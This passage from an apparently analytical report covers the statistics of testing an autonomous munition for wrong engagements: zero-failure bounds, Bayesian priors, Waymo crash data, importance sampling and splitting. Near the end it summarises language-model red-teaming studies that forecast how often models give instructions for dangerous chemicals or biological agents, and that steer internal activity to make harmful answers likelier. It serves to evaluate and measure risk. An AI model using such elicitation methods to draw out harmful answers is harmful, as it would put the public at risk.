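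The evidence for asking experts for ranges, rather than single values, is stronger. Cooke and colleagues found that averaging only the experts' middle values gave errors typically 1.46 times as large as averaging their full distributions with equal weights, and 1.65 times as large as the best performance weighting. An army that can't find good test questions for its engineers can therefore still get much of the benefit by asking them for ranges and averaging the full distributions.

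### Probabilistic risk assessment for AI

Probabilistic risk assessment combines lists of hazards, trees and expert judgements into an overall estimate. The nuclear and aerospace industries have used it for decades. Wisakanto and colleagues adapted it for general-purpose AI systems, but not specifically for weapons. Assessors describe a path from a feature of the system to a harm, and estimate the probability of each step given the steps before it. They then place the outcome in one of nine likelihood bands and one of six severity bands. The highest likelihood band runs from even odds to 1 in 10, and the lowest covers anything rarer than 1 in a trillion.

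The bands refer to a whole assessment period, such as a year, so assessors must also estimate how many opportunities for harm there will be. Members of a team make separate estimates, discuss large differences and then keep the highest estimate that remains. This is a reasonable precaution, but the result is deliberately pessimistic and shouldn't be read as the team's best guess.

One objection is that the inputs are guesses, so their product is too. If each of the three inputs to the munition's fault tree could be wrong by a factor of three in either direction, the estimated probability could be anywhere from 1 in 54 million to 1 in 74,000, even if the failures are independent. Wisakanto and colleagues accept much of this. They say that people struggle to tell very low probabilities apart, that rare events leave little data for checking an estimate, and that different assessors may reach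 different results. According to Cooke and colleagues, the US Defense Intelligence Agency adopted experts' subjective probabilities in 1976 and dropped them a few years later because nobody had validated them.

Wisakanto and colleagues reply that writing the guesses down lets other people criticise them, and that a rough band is more useful than calling a harm "plausible". For example, a reviewer who sees the 4% for jamming in the munition's fault tree can object that this enemy jams almost everywhere, and can work out that 40% would raise the strike rate about tenfold, to 1 in 14,000, even without the smoke. Engineers can also update the guesses as test results arrive.

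This only helps if somebody checks the estimates, and checking can't correct a branch that nobody wrote down. The tests also have to match the tree. If testers try the geographic check one week and the abort link the next, they may confirm the 1% and the 5% without discovering that the two fail together. To find that out, they have to switch on a jammer and record both in the same encounter.

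## Probabilities counted in trials

Once a prototype flies, testers can replace the engineers' guesses with counts. They drive civilian vehicles through the search area and record how often the munition attacks one. To avoid using up a weapon each time, they can run the software on a reusable drone and record whether it commits to a dive. A good munition will rarely or never attack a civilian vehicle during the tests, so the testers have to work out what they can infer about the probability of an attack from a count of zero.

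### The zero-failure rule

Suppose the munition meets 1,000 civilian vehicles and attacks none of them. Its true error rate is probably not zero. A munition that wrongly attacks 1 vehicle in 1,000 on average would attack none of 1,000 about 37% of the time, so this result is weak evidence against that rate. It is strong evidence against a rate of 1 in 100, which would produce the same result only about 4 times in 100,000.

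The usual method finds the rate at which a clean record would be just 5% likely. If the munition makes the error with probability p in each encounter, and the encounters are independent, the chance of n clean encounters in a row is (1 − p)^n. The testers therefore solve

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

For small p, the solution is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3 and the logarithm of 1 − p is about −p. After 1,000 clean encounters, p is about 0.3%, or 1 in 330.

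This p is a 95% upper confidence bound. If the method used to compute it were applied to many tests, the bound would be at or above the true rate in 95% of them. The chance that this particular munition's rate is below the bound may not be 95%, because that chance also depends on what people knew about the munition before the test.

The same equation gives the number of clean encounters needed to support a claim. The last column assumes 20 encounters per flight hour, as in the earlier example.

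| Claimed rate is below | Clean encounters needed | Flight time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 15 hours |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 150 hours |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 1,500 hours |
| 1 in 100,000 | 299,572 | 15,000 hours |

An army could manage 150 hours in a few weeks, but 15,000 hours would take about five years with one drone flying eight hours every day.

A single wrong engagement makes the test much longer. The testers now need the chance of one error or none to be 5%:

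(1 − p)^n + np(1 − p)^(n−1) = 0.05

Allowing one error raises the number of encounters needed to support the 1-in-1,000 claim from 2,995 to about 4,740. Allowing two raises it to about 6,300, and allowing ten raises it to about 17,000. The testers have to choose how many errors to allow before the test starts. If they aim for 2,995 clean encounters and extend the test to 4,740 only after seeing an error, a munition with a true error rate of exactly 1 in 1,000 will pass nearly 8% of the time, so the bound no longer has 95% confidence.

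A short test that allows no errors often fails good weapons. A munition with a true error rate of 1 in 3,000, a third of the claimed rate, would make at least one error in 2,995 encounters, and so fail, about 63% of the time. A munition would need a true rate of about 1 in 28,000 to have a 90% chance of passing. A test of 17,000 encounters that allows ten errors takes nearly six times as many trials, but it protects equally well against a bad munition, and the 1-in-3,000 munition would pass it 97% of the time.

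### What the rule assumes

The trials have to be independent, which is easy to get wrong. Suppose the testers borrow 30 tractors, fly past each one 100 times, and see no errors in the 3,000 encounters. If errors depended only on chance, this would support an upper bound of 1 in 1,000 on the error rate. But if the network always mistakes some tractors for tanks and never mistakes the others, 99 of the 100 passes over each tractor add no information. The testers have then sampled only 30 tractors, and the upper bound on the share of tractors that the munition would attack is 9.5%.

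The system must also stay the same throughout the trials. If engineers change the software after an error, the earlier encounters tested a different weapon. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (1993), Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini point out that a bad repair can introduce a new fault, with no limit to how much worse it could be. They see no way to become confident in a repair except to run the software for a long time without a failure. Statistical models of how software improves as engineers fix it can use the earlier data, but only by making assumptions about the repairs.

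Engineers who start again with a new version after every failure may eventually get one that passes by chance. If they test ten versions, each with a true failure rate of exactly 1 in 1,000, there is a 40% chance that at least one will complete 2,995 trials without a failure. An official who sees only the successful run would have no way to know how many versions had failed before it.

Finally, the testers have to sample situations in the proportions that the munition will meet in use. In the invented example, the munition wrongly engaged 0.02% of civilian vehicles over clear farmland and 1.2% in smoke or dust, for an overall rate of 1 in 1,000. It would have the intended 5% chance of passing a representative test, but a 55% chance if the testers flew all 2,995 encounters over clear farmland. The mix of situations can change between the test and the war, and no number of past trials can correct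 for that.

A representative sample also provides weak evidence about rare conditions. Only 5% of the encounters, or about 150 out of 2,995, would take place in smoke or dust. If all 150 were clean, the bound for smoke and dust alone would be about 2%. A commander would therefore learn little about whether the munition is safe in smoke, even from a test large enough to support the overall claim.

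### Spreading a few trials over many conditions

Testers can learn more from a small number of live flights by choosing the conditions of each flight deliberately. Statisticians call this the design of experiments, and the Department of Defense includes it among its recommended methods for autonomous systems. The testers change several conditions together, in a pattern that lets them separate the effects afterwards. They therefore learn about several conditions from each flight, rather than only one, as they would if they changed one condition at a time.

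With so few flights, testers would almost never see a rare wrong engagement, so they record something that varies on every flight. For the munition this could be the score from 0 to 100 that the software gives a tractor for looking like an armoured vehicle. Suppose it attacks at 55 or above, and the testers want to study low sun, dust and partial cover from trees. These three conditions have eight combinations, but the testers can afford only four flights:

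| Flight | Low sun | Dust | Trees | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | no | no | yes | 40 |
| 2 | yes | no | no | 40 |
| 3 | no | yes | no | 40 |
| 4 | yes | yes | yes | 60 |

Each condition is present on two flights and absent on two, and every pair of conditions occurs in all four combinations of present and absent. To estimate the effect of dust, the testers compare the average score with dust (50) to the average without it (40), so all four flights contribute to the estimate. They do the same for low sun and trees. Each of the three conditions appears to add ten points.

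That conclusion could be wrong. Suppose that trees have no effect, and that low sun and dust have no effect separately but add 20 points when they occur together. These four flights would produce the same scores. The testers would predict a score of 50 for a tractor in the open with low sun and dust, a combination they never tested, and conclude that the munition would not attack it. The true score would be 60, and the munition would attack.

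With this design, testers save flights by assuming that combinations of conditions have no special effects. They can relax the assumption by flying more combinations. Flying all eight combinations would have exposed this problem, and with larger designs testers can separate the effects of pairs while still ignoring those of three or more conditions together. For the 18 weather and terrain factors in the earlier example, with four values each, a few dozen well-chosen tests can include every pair of values at least once, but almost none of the larger combinations.

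The assumption is reasonable for many mechanical systems but hard to justify for a neural network, where a small change in conditions can have a large effect. A designed experiment is a good way to find which conditions deserve more testing, but the zero-failure rule doesn't apply to its results because the tests are deliberately unrepresentative.

### When the required rate is very low

For some systems even a huge test programme would be too small. Civil aviation requires fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours from the most critical equipment. Littlewood and Strigini think this requirement is sensible because it amounts to about a 10% chance of one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years.

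Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, calculated how much testing it would take to measure such rates. They considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. On average, one copy would run for 10 billion hours, more than a million years, before its first failure. Testing 10,000 copies at once would reduce the average wait to 114 years, and a single failure would still give only a rough estimate of the rate.

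Butler and Finelli describe one exception, a system that receives one input a day and that testers can check in a tenth of a second per input. Such a system would need only about 1.3 years of testing. They did not think this helped with aircraft controls, which process ten or more inputs a second. This exception is more relevant to the munition, which meets a vehicle every few minutes, provided testers can simulate the encounters quickly and realistically.

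According to Littlewood and Strigini, someone who knows only that a system has run for 1,000 hours without failing should give even odds that it will run for another 1,000. To give even odds of a billion hours without failure, that person would first have to watch it run for a billion hours without failing. Other evidence, such as the record of the development method, can also give limited confidence. If a method has produced n successful systems out of n, and nobody had any earlier reason to trust it, the estimated probability that the next will succeed is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes in a row, this is 11/12, which leaves about an 8% chance of failure.

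These papers support a narrower conclusion than the one people often cite them for, that testing can't establish the safety of software. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), which looks back at the debate, Littlewood and Strigini deny ever having set a fixed numerical limit on what testers can establish, which they say depends on the system, the evidence and the money available. They add that computers have since made huge numbers of simulated tests affordable, so more of the remaining doubt is about whether the test equipment is sound and whether it can recognise a wrong answer.

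The munition's error rate is in a different range. At 1 error per 1,000 civilian vehicles and 20 vehicles an hour, it makes a wrong engagement every 50 flight hours. Butler and Finelli class anything worse than one failure per 1,000 hours as low reliability, and their argument does not rule out an army testing a claim like this one. Littlewood and Strigini observe that military systems often have lower safety requirements than similar civil ones, because protection against an enemy takes sophisticated technology, which conflicts with the simple design needed to protect against the system's own faults.

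The number of trials becomes a problem again if the army wants to avoid wrong engagements altogether. For a 95% chance of no wrong engagement in a campaign with 10,000 civilian vehicles, the munition would need an error rate of about 1 in 195,000. The zero-failure rule would then require about 584,000 encounters without an error, which is 58 times as many as in the campaign. That ratio is the same for a campaign of any size, so only a weapon that the army expects to use very little could pass such a test at a reasonable cost.

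### What driverless cars have measured

Driverless cars raise the same problem, but better data are available. *Driving to Safety* (2016), by Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, calculates how far such cars would have to drive to demonstrate their safety. American drivers caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. Under the zero-failure rule, driverless cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death for testers to show with 95% confidence that they do no worse. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance.

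Answering other questions would take far more driving. To estimate a death rate to within 20%, testers would have to observe about 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles at the human rate. Showing that cars are 20% safer than people, with an 80% chance of detecting the difference, would take 11 billion miles. If the cars were only 5% safer, it would take 215 billion miles, or nearly 10,000 years for the same fleet. By the same calculation, estimating the munition's error rate to within 20%, if that rate were 1 in 1,000, would take about 96,000 encounters, including about 96 wrong engagements.

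Injuries are more common than deaths, so testing the injury rate takes fewer miles. Kalra and Paddock found that 3.9 million miles without an injury would show that self-driving cars' injury rate is no higher than the human rate. They concluded that companies could not prove the cars safe by test-driving alone before selling them, and that some uncertainty would remain even with other methods.

Google's test fleet had driven about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode when they wrote. Its successor Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, reports 271.3 million miles with no human driver through June 2026. Over that distance it had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% fewer than the estimated 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. Its rate of crashes that killed or seriously injured somebody was 0.01 per million miles, 95% lower than the estimated 0.21 for human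 drivers.

Those percentages imply that Waymo had only about three of these serious crashes. With so few, the upper bound matters more than the estimate. Over 271.3 million miles, the 95% upper bound is about 0.03 per million miles, which is only a seventh of the human rate. This result is convincing, and it took far fewer miles than Kalra and Paddock's largest figures because the difference is so large. The evidence on deaths is inconclusive. The fleet has driven almost the 275 million miles that Kalra and Paddock calculated, but their figure assumed no deaths and a constant rate, and Waymo says it still has too few miles for a statistically significant comparison of fatal crashes.

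The company produced these figures itself, but independent researchers have found similar results. In *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) examined about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. Its researchers removed duplicate reports and minor scrapes that a human driver would not have reported to the police. Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers, and 81% fewer crashes that injured somebody. The reduction was only 35% in San Francisco, and in Austin, where the sample was small, the rate was 4% higher than for human drivers. The researchers could not calculate rates for other companies because those companies don't publish their mileage.

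Some of the assumptions behind the zero-failure rule fail here. Waymo's figures combine many software versions, so they don't describe a single fixed system. They cover surface streets, not motorways, in cities with little snow. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, reports that nearly half of the company's miles in California carry no passenger, which leaves fewer people to injure. Waymo replies that crashes in which an airbag inflated in any vehicle also fell by 82%, and its own airbags inflate even when the car is empty. This seems to answer most of the objection well.

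Waymo's record is a rare measurement of the harm rate of a system with learned components over a very large number of trials. Kalra and Paddock asked what a company could prove before releasing its cars to the public. Waymo accumulated much of its mileage after release, by carrying paying passengers, so its record doesn't refute them. An army could collect comparable data on a munition only by using it in a war, and would often have trouble finding out what the munition had hit.

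### Adding what people knew before the test

The zero-failure rule makes no use of what the army knew before testing began. That seems wasteful if an earlier model of the munition had a good record, or if engineers have checked the software thoroughly. Bayesian inference uses that knowledge. The testers first describe how likely they think each possible error rate is, in a prior distribution. They then update it with the test results to get a posterior distribution. This gives the probability that the munition's error rate is below a limit, which a confidence bound does not.

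A convenient prior for an error rate is the beta distribution. It has two parameters, a and b, and gives each rate p a weight proportional to

p^(a−1) × (1 − p)^(b−1)

If the munition makes k errors in n encounters, the posterior is another beta distribution with parameters a + k and b + n − k. The update adds errors to a and clean encounters to b, so the prior works much like a record of earlier trials.

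Testers who have no prior opinion about the rate can set both parameters to 1, which makes every rate from 0 to 100% equally likely at the start. After n clean encounters, the probability that the rate is above p is (1 − p)^(n+1). To be 95% sure that the rate is below 1 in 1,000, the testers need 2,994 clean encounters, one fewer than under the zero-failure rule.

Suppose the engineers choose a = 1 and b = 2,000. Before any testing, this prior gives a probability of 0.999^2000, or 14%, that the rate is above 1 in 1,000, so they are already 86% sure that the munition is good enough. After n clean encounters the probability is 0.999^(2000+n), which falls to 5% when n is 995, so the prior has replaced 2,000 trials, or two thirds of the test.

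The shorter test is riskier for the army. If the true error rate is exactly 1 in 1,000, the munition has a 37% chance of completing 995 encounters without an error, compared with 5% for the full test. The shorter test is justified only if the engineers had good reasons for their 86%. They might have relied on results from an older munition with similar software or on expert judgement, although Colson and Cooke found that most experts do poorly when analysts check their stated uncertainty.

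The engineers may be able to defend the 86%, but they probably can't defend the rest of the curve, which also assigns a probability to the rate being below 1 in 5,000, or between 1 in 900 and 1 in 800. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, argue that choosing a complete distribution for mathematical convenience adds assumptions that nobody meant to make. These assumptions do little harm when there are plenty of data, but when a test produces few failures or none, they can determine the answer, which may then be dangerously optimistic.

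### Assuming only part of a prior

Zhao and colleagues recommend conservative Bayesian inference, in which the assessors state only the beliefs they can defend. Many prior distributions will fit those beliefs, and the assessors report the least favourable answer that any of them gives after the test.

Suppose the engineers say only that they are 86% sure the rate is no higher than 1 in 1,000. In the worst case, the true rate is either exactly at that limit or slightly above it. Clean encounters are almost equally likely either way, so the probability stays at 86% however long the test lasts. With the beta prior, 995 clean encounters raised the probability to 95%, but that increase depended entirely on the shape of the curve.

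To learn something from the test, the engineers need some confidence in a stricter goal than the limit. Call the goal ε, their confidence in it θ, and the limit p. After n clean encounters, the worst-case probability that the rate is below the limit is

θ(1 − ε)^n / [θ(1 − ε)^n + (1 − θ)(1 − p)^n]

The first term represents a munition that only just meets the goal, and the second represents one that only just misses the limit. The table shows the number of clean encounters needed to reach 95%, with a goal of 1 in 10,000 and a limit of 1 in 1,000.

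| Prior confidence in the goal | Clean encounters needed |
|---|---|
| 50% | 3,270 |
| 80% | 1,731 |
| 90% | 830 |

Engineers who are already 80% sure the system meets the goal can run a test about two fifths shorter than the zero-failure rule requires. If they are only 50% sure, they need a slightly longer test than the rule requires. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) similarly concludes that the method could make testing driverless cars feasible if confidence is already fairly high. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) reports that the worst-case answer approaches the ordinary Bayesian one as assessors specify more of the prior.

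A single error can cancel the reduction in testing. Zhao and colleagues also have the assessors state the lowest rate they consider possible, since even perfect software can't prevent every hardware fault. If that rate is 1 in a million for the munition, one error raises the required test from 1,731 encounters to about 8,500, well above the 4,740 of the ordinary method. This is because the engineers' 80% might have rested entirely on the belief that the munition was nearly perfect, and a nearly perfect munition would hardly ever make an error in a test of this size.

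The value of the method therefore depends mainly on where θ comes from. Zhao and colleagues suggest simulations, checks on simple safety systems that don't use machine learning, and the record of similar products. For the munition, engineers could examine the code that keeps it inside the marked area and become quite sure that it works. But that would not show how often the network mistakes a tractor for a tank inside that area, and for the network they would need a track record. If four earlier networks had all met the same goal, Littlewood and Strigini's formula would give the fifth a 5/6, or 83%, chance of meeting it.

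That figure is justified only if the fifth network resembles the first four and somebody has measured the error rates of those four in service. Confirming the goal of 1 in 10,000 by the zero-failure rule would have taken about 30,000 failure-free encounters for each network, or 120,000 for all four. An army with those records could run about 1,500 fewer encounters in the next test, but without them it has little basis for a figure like 80% and would do better to plan for the full 2,995.

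## Rare behaviours and simulation

Live trials can support a claim of about 1 error in 1,000 encounters, but some behaviours need to be much rarer than that. Suppose the army wants the munition to attack no more than 1 in 100,000 of the ambulances it meets. Under the zero-failure rule, testers would have to stage about 300,000 encounters with ambulances without a single attack. In a simulation, a computer generates the terrain, weather and vehicles, feeds the resulting pictures to the munition's software and records whether it commits to a dive. Simulated encounters are cheap and safe, but the measured error rate applies to the simulated world, which may differ from the real one.

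### Why plain random simulation is slow

The simplest method is Monte Carlo simulation. Engineers draw encounters at random, in the proportions they expect in the field, and divide the number of attacks by the number of runs. If the true rate is p and they make n runs, the typical error of the estimate, as a fraction of p, is

√((1 − p) / (np)), or about 1/√(np) when p is small

The error depends on how many attacks the engineers see, since np is the expected number of attacks. They need to see about 100 for an error of 10%. If the system attacks in 1 of every 100,000 runs, that takes ten million runs, and halving the error takes four times as many runs.

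Whether ten million runs are practical depends on how long each one takes. At one second each, 1,000 computers would finish in under three hours. If realistic images made each run take ten minutes, the same computers would need about 70 days, and the engineers would have to start again whenever developers retrained the network. The Department of Defense guidebook says that some autonomy software is built to run only at real-time speed, so a faster simulation of it may be less realistic.

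### Making dangerous situations more common

With importance sampling, engineers simulate dangerous situations more often than they occur and then correct for having done so. Let p(x) be the probability of encounter x in the field and q(x) its probability in the simulation. The engineers draw n encounters from q and compute

estimate = (1/n) × sum over runs of I(x) × p(x)/q(x)

Here I(x) is 1 if the munition attacks and 0 if it doesn't, and p(x)/q(x) is the weight of the run. An encounter that is 500 times as common in the simulation as in the field has a weight of 1/500.

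Suppose 0.1% of ambulances stand beside a wrecked tank, and the munition attacks 1% of those and no others. The true rate is then 1 in 100,000. The engineers make 20,000 runs and put a wrecked tank in half of them:

| Situation | Share in field | Share in simulation | Weight | Runs | Attacks | Weighted attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beside a wrecked tank | 0.1% | 50% | 0.002 | 10,000 | 100 | 0.2 |
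| Anywhere else | 99.9% | 50% | 1.998 | 10,000 | 0 | 0 |

The estimate is 0.2/20,000, or 1 in 100,000, with an error of about 10%. Plain simulation would need 500 times as many runs to be as accurate. The engineers can also reuse the results if their assumptions about field conditions change. For example, if they learn that 1% of ambulances stand beside wrecked tanks, they can reweight the same runs and get a new estimate of 1 in 10,000.

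The method can fail badly if the engineers misjudge where the danger is. Suppose the munition also attacks 1 in 100,000 of the other ambulances, so that the true rate is 2 in 100,000. About 90% of the time, the 10,000 runs without a wrecked tank will contain no attack, and the engineers will report half the true rate with the same apparent error of 10%. If they see one attack in those runs, its large weight will push the estimate to about 11 in 100,000. The estimates would average to the true rate over many repetitions, but an army that runs the simulation once will almost certainly get a wrong answer.

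Weights also become erratic when engineers alter many random choices, because a run's weight is the product of one ratio per choice. If each of 100 choices multiplies the weight by either 0.5 or 1.5, with equal probability, the average weight is 1 but a typical run has a weight below one millionth. A few very unusual runs then determine the estimate. In *Intelligent driving intelligence test for autonomous vehicles with naturalistic and adversarial environment*, Feng, Yan and colleagues (2021) propose altering only the few variables that matter most and leaving the rest natural. They argue that this suits road crashes because most involve one or two vehicles for a short time.

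### A test with hostile traffic

*Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, 2023) applied this idea to a driverless car in simulated motorway traffic. The surrounding cars drive normally most of the time, but at selected moments a neural network makes one of them more likely to do something dangerous, such as cutting in. The researchers trained the network only on moments when a crash was possible, discarding more than 99% of the time steps.

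In ordinary simulated traffic, the car crashed about once in 6.3 million runs of 400 metres. In the hostile traffic, it crashed about once in 310 runs. After weighting, the two crash rates agreed. To estimate the rate to within 30%, the researchers needed about 91,000 runs on average in hostile traffic and 190 million in ordinary traffic, about 2,100 times as many.

They then drove a real car among virtual vehicles on two test tracks and reached the same precision after 156 tests on one and 117 on the other. Ordinary traffic would have required more than 20 million tests on each track. These figures leave out the computing needed to train the network, but the researchers reused one trained network on a second driving system and still got a speed-up of about 1,000 times.

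Feng and colleagues call their estimate unbiased because on average it equals the crash rate in their ordinary simulation. They did not compare it with a real crash rate. They varied the traffic and the roads but not the weather, and virtual vehicles can't show how well a car's sensors detect real ones. For the munition, weather and recognition are the main sources of error. One way of training the network made crashes more frequent during training but still produced an estimate that was too low.

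Researchers have since tried to use even fewer tests. *Test case sampling optimization for safety validation of automated driving systems* describes estimating an accident rate from 118 selected cases of 15 seconds each, or about half an hour of driving. Each case produces only a pass or a fail, so the estimated rate depends heavily on the weight given to each case, and an error in one large weight could affect the estimate more than the car's behaviour does.

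### Reaching a rare event in stages

Splitting, also called subset simulation, reaches a rare event through a chain of less rare ones. To use it, engineers need a measure of how close each run came to the event. For the munition, they could use the software's armoured-vehicle score, where a score of 55 or above again leads to an attack.

They start with 1,000 random encounters and find the score that the top 100 exceed. They keep those 100, copy them, and make small random changes to the copies, such as moving the sun or thickening the dust. They reject changes that take the score back below the threshold, and accept the others in proportions that match how common the conditions are in the field. The result is 1,000 encounters that represent the worst 10%. They then repeat the process on these:

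| Stage | Score that 10% of the runs reach | Estimated probability of that score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24 | 1 in 10 |
| 2 | 35 | 1 in 100 |
| 3 | 43 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 4 | 50 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 5 | 55 (attack) | 1 in 100,000 |

The estimate is the product of the shares at each stage:

P(attack) = P(score ≥ 24) × P(score ≥ 35 given ≥ 24) × … × P(score ≥ 55 given ≥ 50)

These five stages take about 5,000 runs and give an error of about 21% at best. Reducing that error to 10% would take about 22,500 runs, still far fewer than ten million. The real error is usually larger because copies of the same encounter resemble each other. *Sequential Monte Carlo for Network Resilience Assessment and Control (2026)* describes the estimate as unbiased only under ideal independent sampling. *A Taxonomy of Distance Metrics for Time-Sensitive Importance Splitting (2026)* points out that efficiency depends strongly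 on the choice of thresholds.

Splitting works poorly when there are no near misses. Suppose a rare model of ambulance scores 90 from one angle and 10 from every other. The engineers will probably discard it at the first stage, because its usual score of 10 doesn't suggest a problem. Learned components can change their output this abruptly, so a smooth series of thresholds doesn't show that the engineers have found every route to an attack.

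### Finding a failure is different from estimating its rate

In adaptive stress testing, a program learns by trial and error how to make a simulated system fail. It controls disturbances such as sensor noise or the movements of other vehicles. It gets a reward for causing a failure and a penalty for using improbable disturbances, so it tends to find fairly likely ways for the system to fail. In boundary search, which the Department of Defense guidebook recommends, software looks for conditions where a small change in the input greatly changes the system's behaviour. Testers can then fly the munition in those conditions.

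Neither method gives a rate by itself. If a search program finds 40 attacks on ambulances in 1,000 runs, the 4% mostly reflects how good the program is at searching. The 40 encounters might all involve an arrangement of smoke and wreckage that occurs once a week, or never. Even if the engineers can calculate the probability of each encounter the program found, the total is only a lower limit, because the program may have missed others. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets (2026)* notes that common search methods usually cover a limited portion of the possible failures.

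A search that finds nothing is also hard to interpret, because the munition may be safe or the program may have searched in the wrong places. Estimating a rate takes more work than searching. Feng and colleagues, who also trained a network only to cause crashes, describe learning to estimate the crash rate without bias as much more complex.

Searching for failures and estimating their probability can support each other. Engineers can use the failures from a search to decide which situations to make more common in importance sampling. *Test Against High-Dimensional Uncertainties (2022)* describes building the simulated distribution around the most likely scenario in each group of dangerous scenarios. If the search has missed a group, the simulations may include too few scenarios from it, and the estimated probability of failure can be too low.

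The same distinction matters for language models, which testers often examine by searching for prompts that provoke bad behaviour. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, used subset simulation to estimate how often models give extremely long or repetitive answers, sometimes with as few as 200 evaluations. To define a probability, they had to specify a distribution of prompts, which they generated mathematically from another model's vocabulary. They say the results are useful for comparing models under the same conditions but are not estimates of how often the behaviour occurs in real use.

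### Extrapolating from the tail

Another approach is to measure the worst cases in a small test and extrapolate from them to a larger number of cases. Most recent work on this for learned systems concerns language models, which are easy to query many thousands of times.

*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) addresses an early version of the problem. It estimates the probability that a small model, given a random input, will output a particular word or word fragment next. When that output is very rare, ordinary sampling almost always gives an estimate of zero, so it can't distinguish a probability of 1 in 10 billion from one 10 billion times smaller. Some of the paper's methods use importance sampling to search for inputs that produce the output. Another splits the model's internal activity on each input into two parts and recombines the parts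 across inputs, which turns n samples into n² artificial ones.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, studied a more practical question: if a model has behaved safely on 1,000 test queries, what will happen on 100,000? A model's answers vary, so each query has its own probability of producing the unwanted behaviour, even if the first answer is harmless. The researchers call this the query's elicitation probability. They estimate it for every test query, and convert each probability p to a value

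ψ = −log(−log p)

Extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, suggests that for many distributions the highest values of ψ lie close to a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of the number of queries. The researchers fit a line to the ten highest values and extend it.

A simplified example with two measured points shows the effect. Suppose the worst query in 100 typically has an elicitation probability of 1 in 10,000, and the worst in 1,000 has one of 1 in 1,000. The exponent (the number of zeros) has fallen from 4 to 3, or by a quarter. On the straight line, it falls by another quarter each time the number of queries grows tenfold:

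| Number of queries | Exponent | Probability for the worst query |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | 4 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1,000 (measured) | 3 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 2.25 | 1 in 180 |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 1.69 | 1 in 49 |

Jones and colleagues tested their method on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemicals and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the worst case among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time, but the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been off by a factor of at least 3,000 on average. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the queries.

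The study is a useful warning that a system with no failures in a small test may still fail at a larger scale, but its estimates are too inaccurate to certify a failure rate. Its test and deployment queries also came from the same distribution, so it does not show what happens when users, or an enemy, change what they do. For the munition, engineers could extrapolate from the ten highest scores among 1,000 simulated ambulances, but this would work only if the rarer errors had the same causes as those high scores. An odd paint scheme on one ambulance in 50,000 would probably not appear in the test, and extrapolating from the other scores could not predict its effect.

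Jones and colleagues mostly measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, because estimating the probability of any harmful answer took too many samples. To reduce that number, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) used importance sampling in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*. They altered a model's internal activity to make harmful answers more likely, sampled from the altered model, and weighted each answer to correct for how much more or less likely the alteration had made it. Their estimates matched those from plain sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

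They also found that small changes in wording could greatly change the estimated probability of a harmful answer. For one model, rephrasing a question raised it from 5 in a trillion to 1.5 in 1,000. An estimate for one query is therefore a poor guide to similar queries, and an army should probably be equally cautious about treating one simulated ambulance as typical of similar-looking ones.

Angell and colleagues used their estimates to accurately forecast the worst case on unseen queries. This test was easier than the earlier one. They split 7,725 paraphrases of 309 questions at random, so nearly every unseen query was a rewording of one they had already tested, and the unseen set was only a little over twice as large as the test set.

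In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) studied Wu and Hilton's problem again, for probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. They found that the importance-sampling methods often returned zero for the rarest outputs, while the recombination method tended to give estimates that were too high. Their own method, a form of splitting applied to the model's internal activity, was often more accurate when they penalised overestimates and underestimates equally. When they penalised underestimates much more heavily, the recombination method could do better because it tended to overestimate. A reviewer deciding whether to field a weapon might reasonably prefer overestimates to underestimates.

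### Checking the simulator

All these methods estimate the rate in a simulation more efficiently, but they can't correct for anything the simulation leaves out. Suppose the munition attacks 1 in 100,000 simulated ambulances, but 1 in 1,000 real ambulances carries camouflage netting that nobody modelled, and the munition attacks 10% of those. The real rate is then about 11 in 100,000. More runs would make the estimate of the simulated rate more precise, but it would still exclude the attacks caused by netting.

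Live trials can put an upper bound on the risk from what the simulator leaves out, but how low that bound can go depends on the number of trials. If the behaviour never occurs in 2,995 live encounters, the 95% upper bound on its rate is still 1 in 1,000. An army that claims a much lower rate from simulation is relying on its confidence in the simulator for the difference. That confidence limits how low a rate it can credibly claim, however many simulations it runs.

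Testers can check a simulator by staging live encounters, recreating each one in the simulation and comparing the munition's scores in the two. The Department of Defense guidebook recommends comparing the variability of the results as well as their average, running the system's actual software in the simulation where practical, and updating the models as the system changes. It describes simulation as a complement to live testing, not a replacement.

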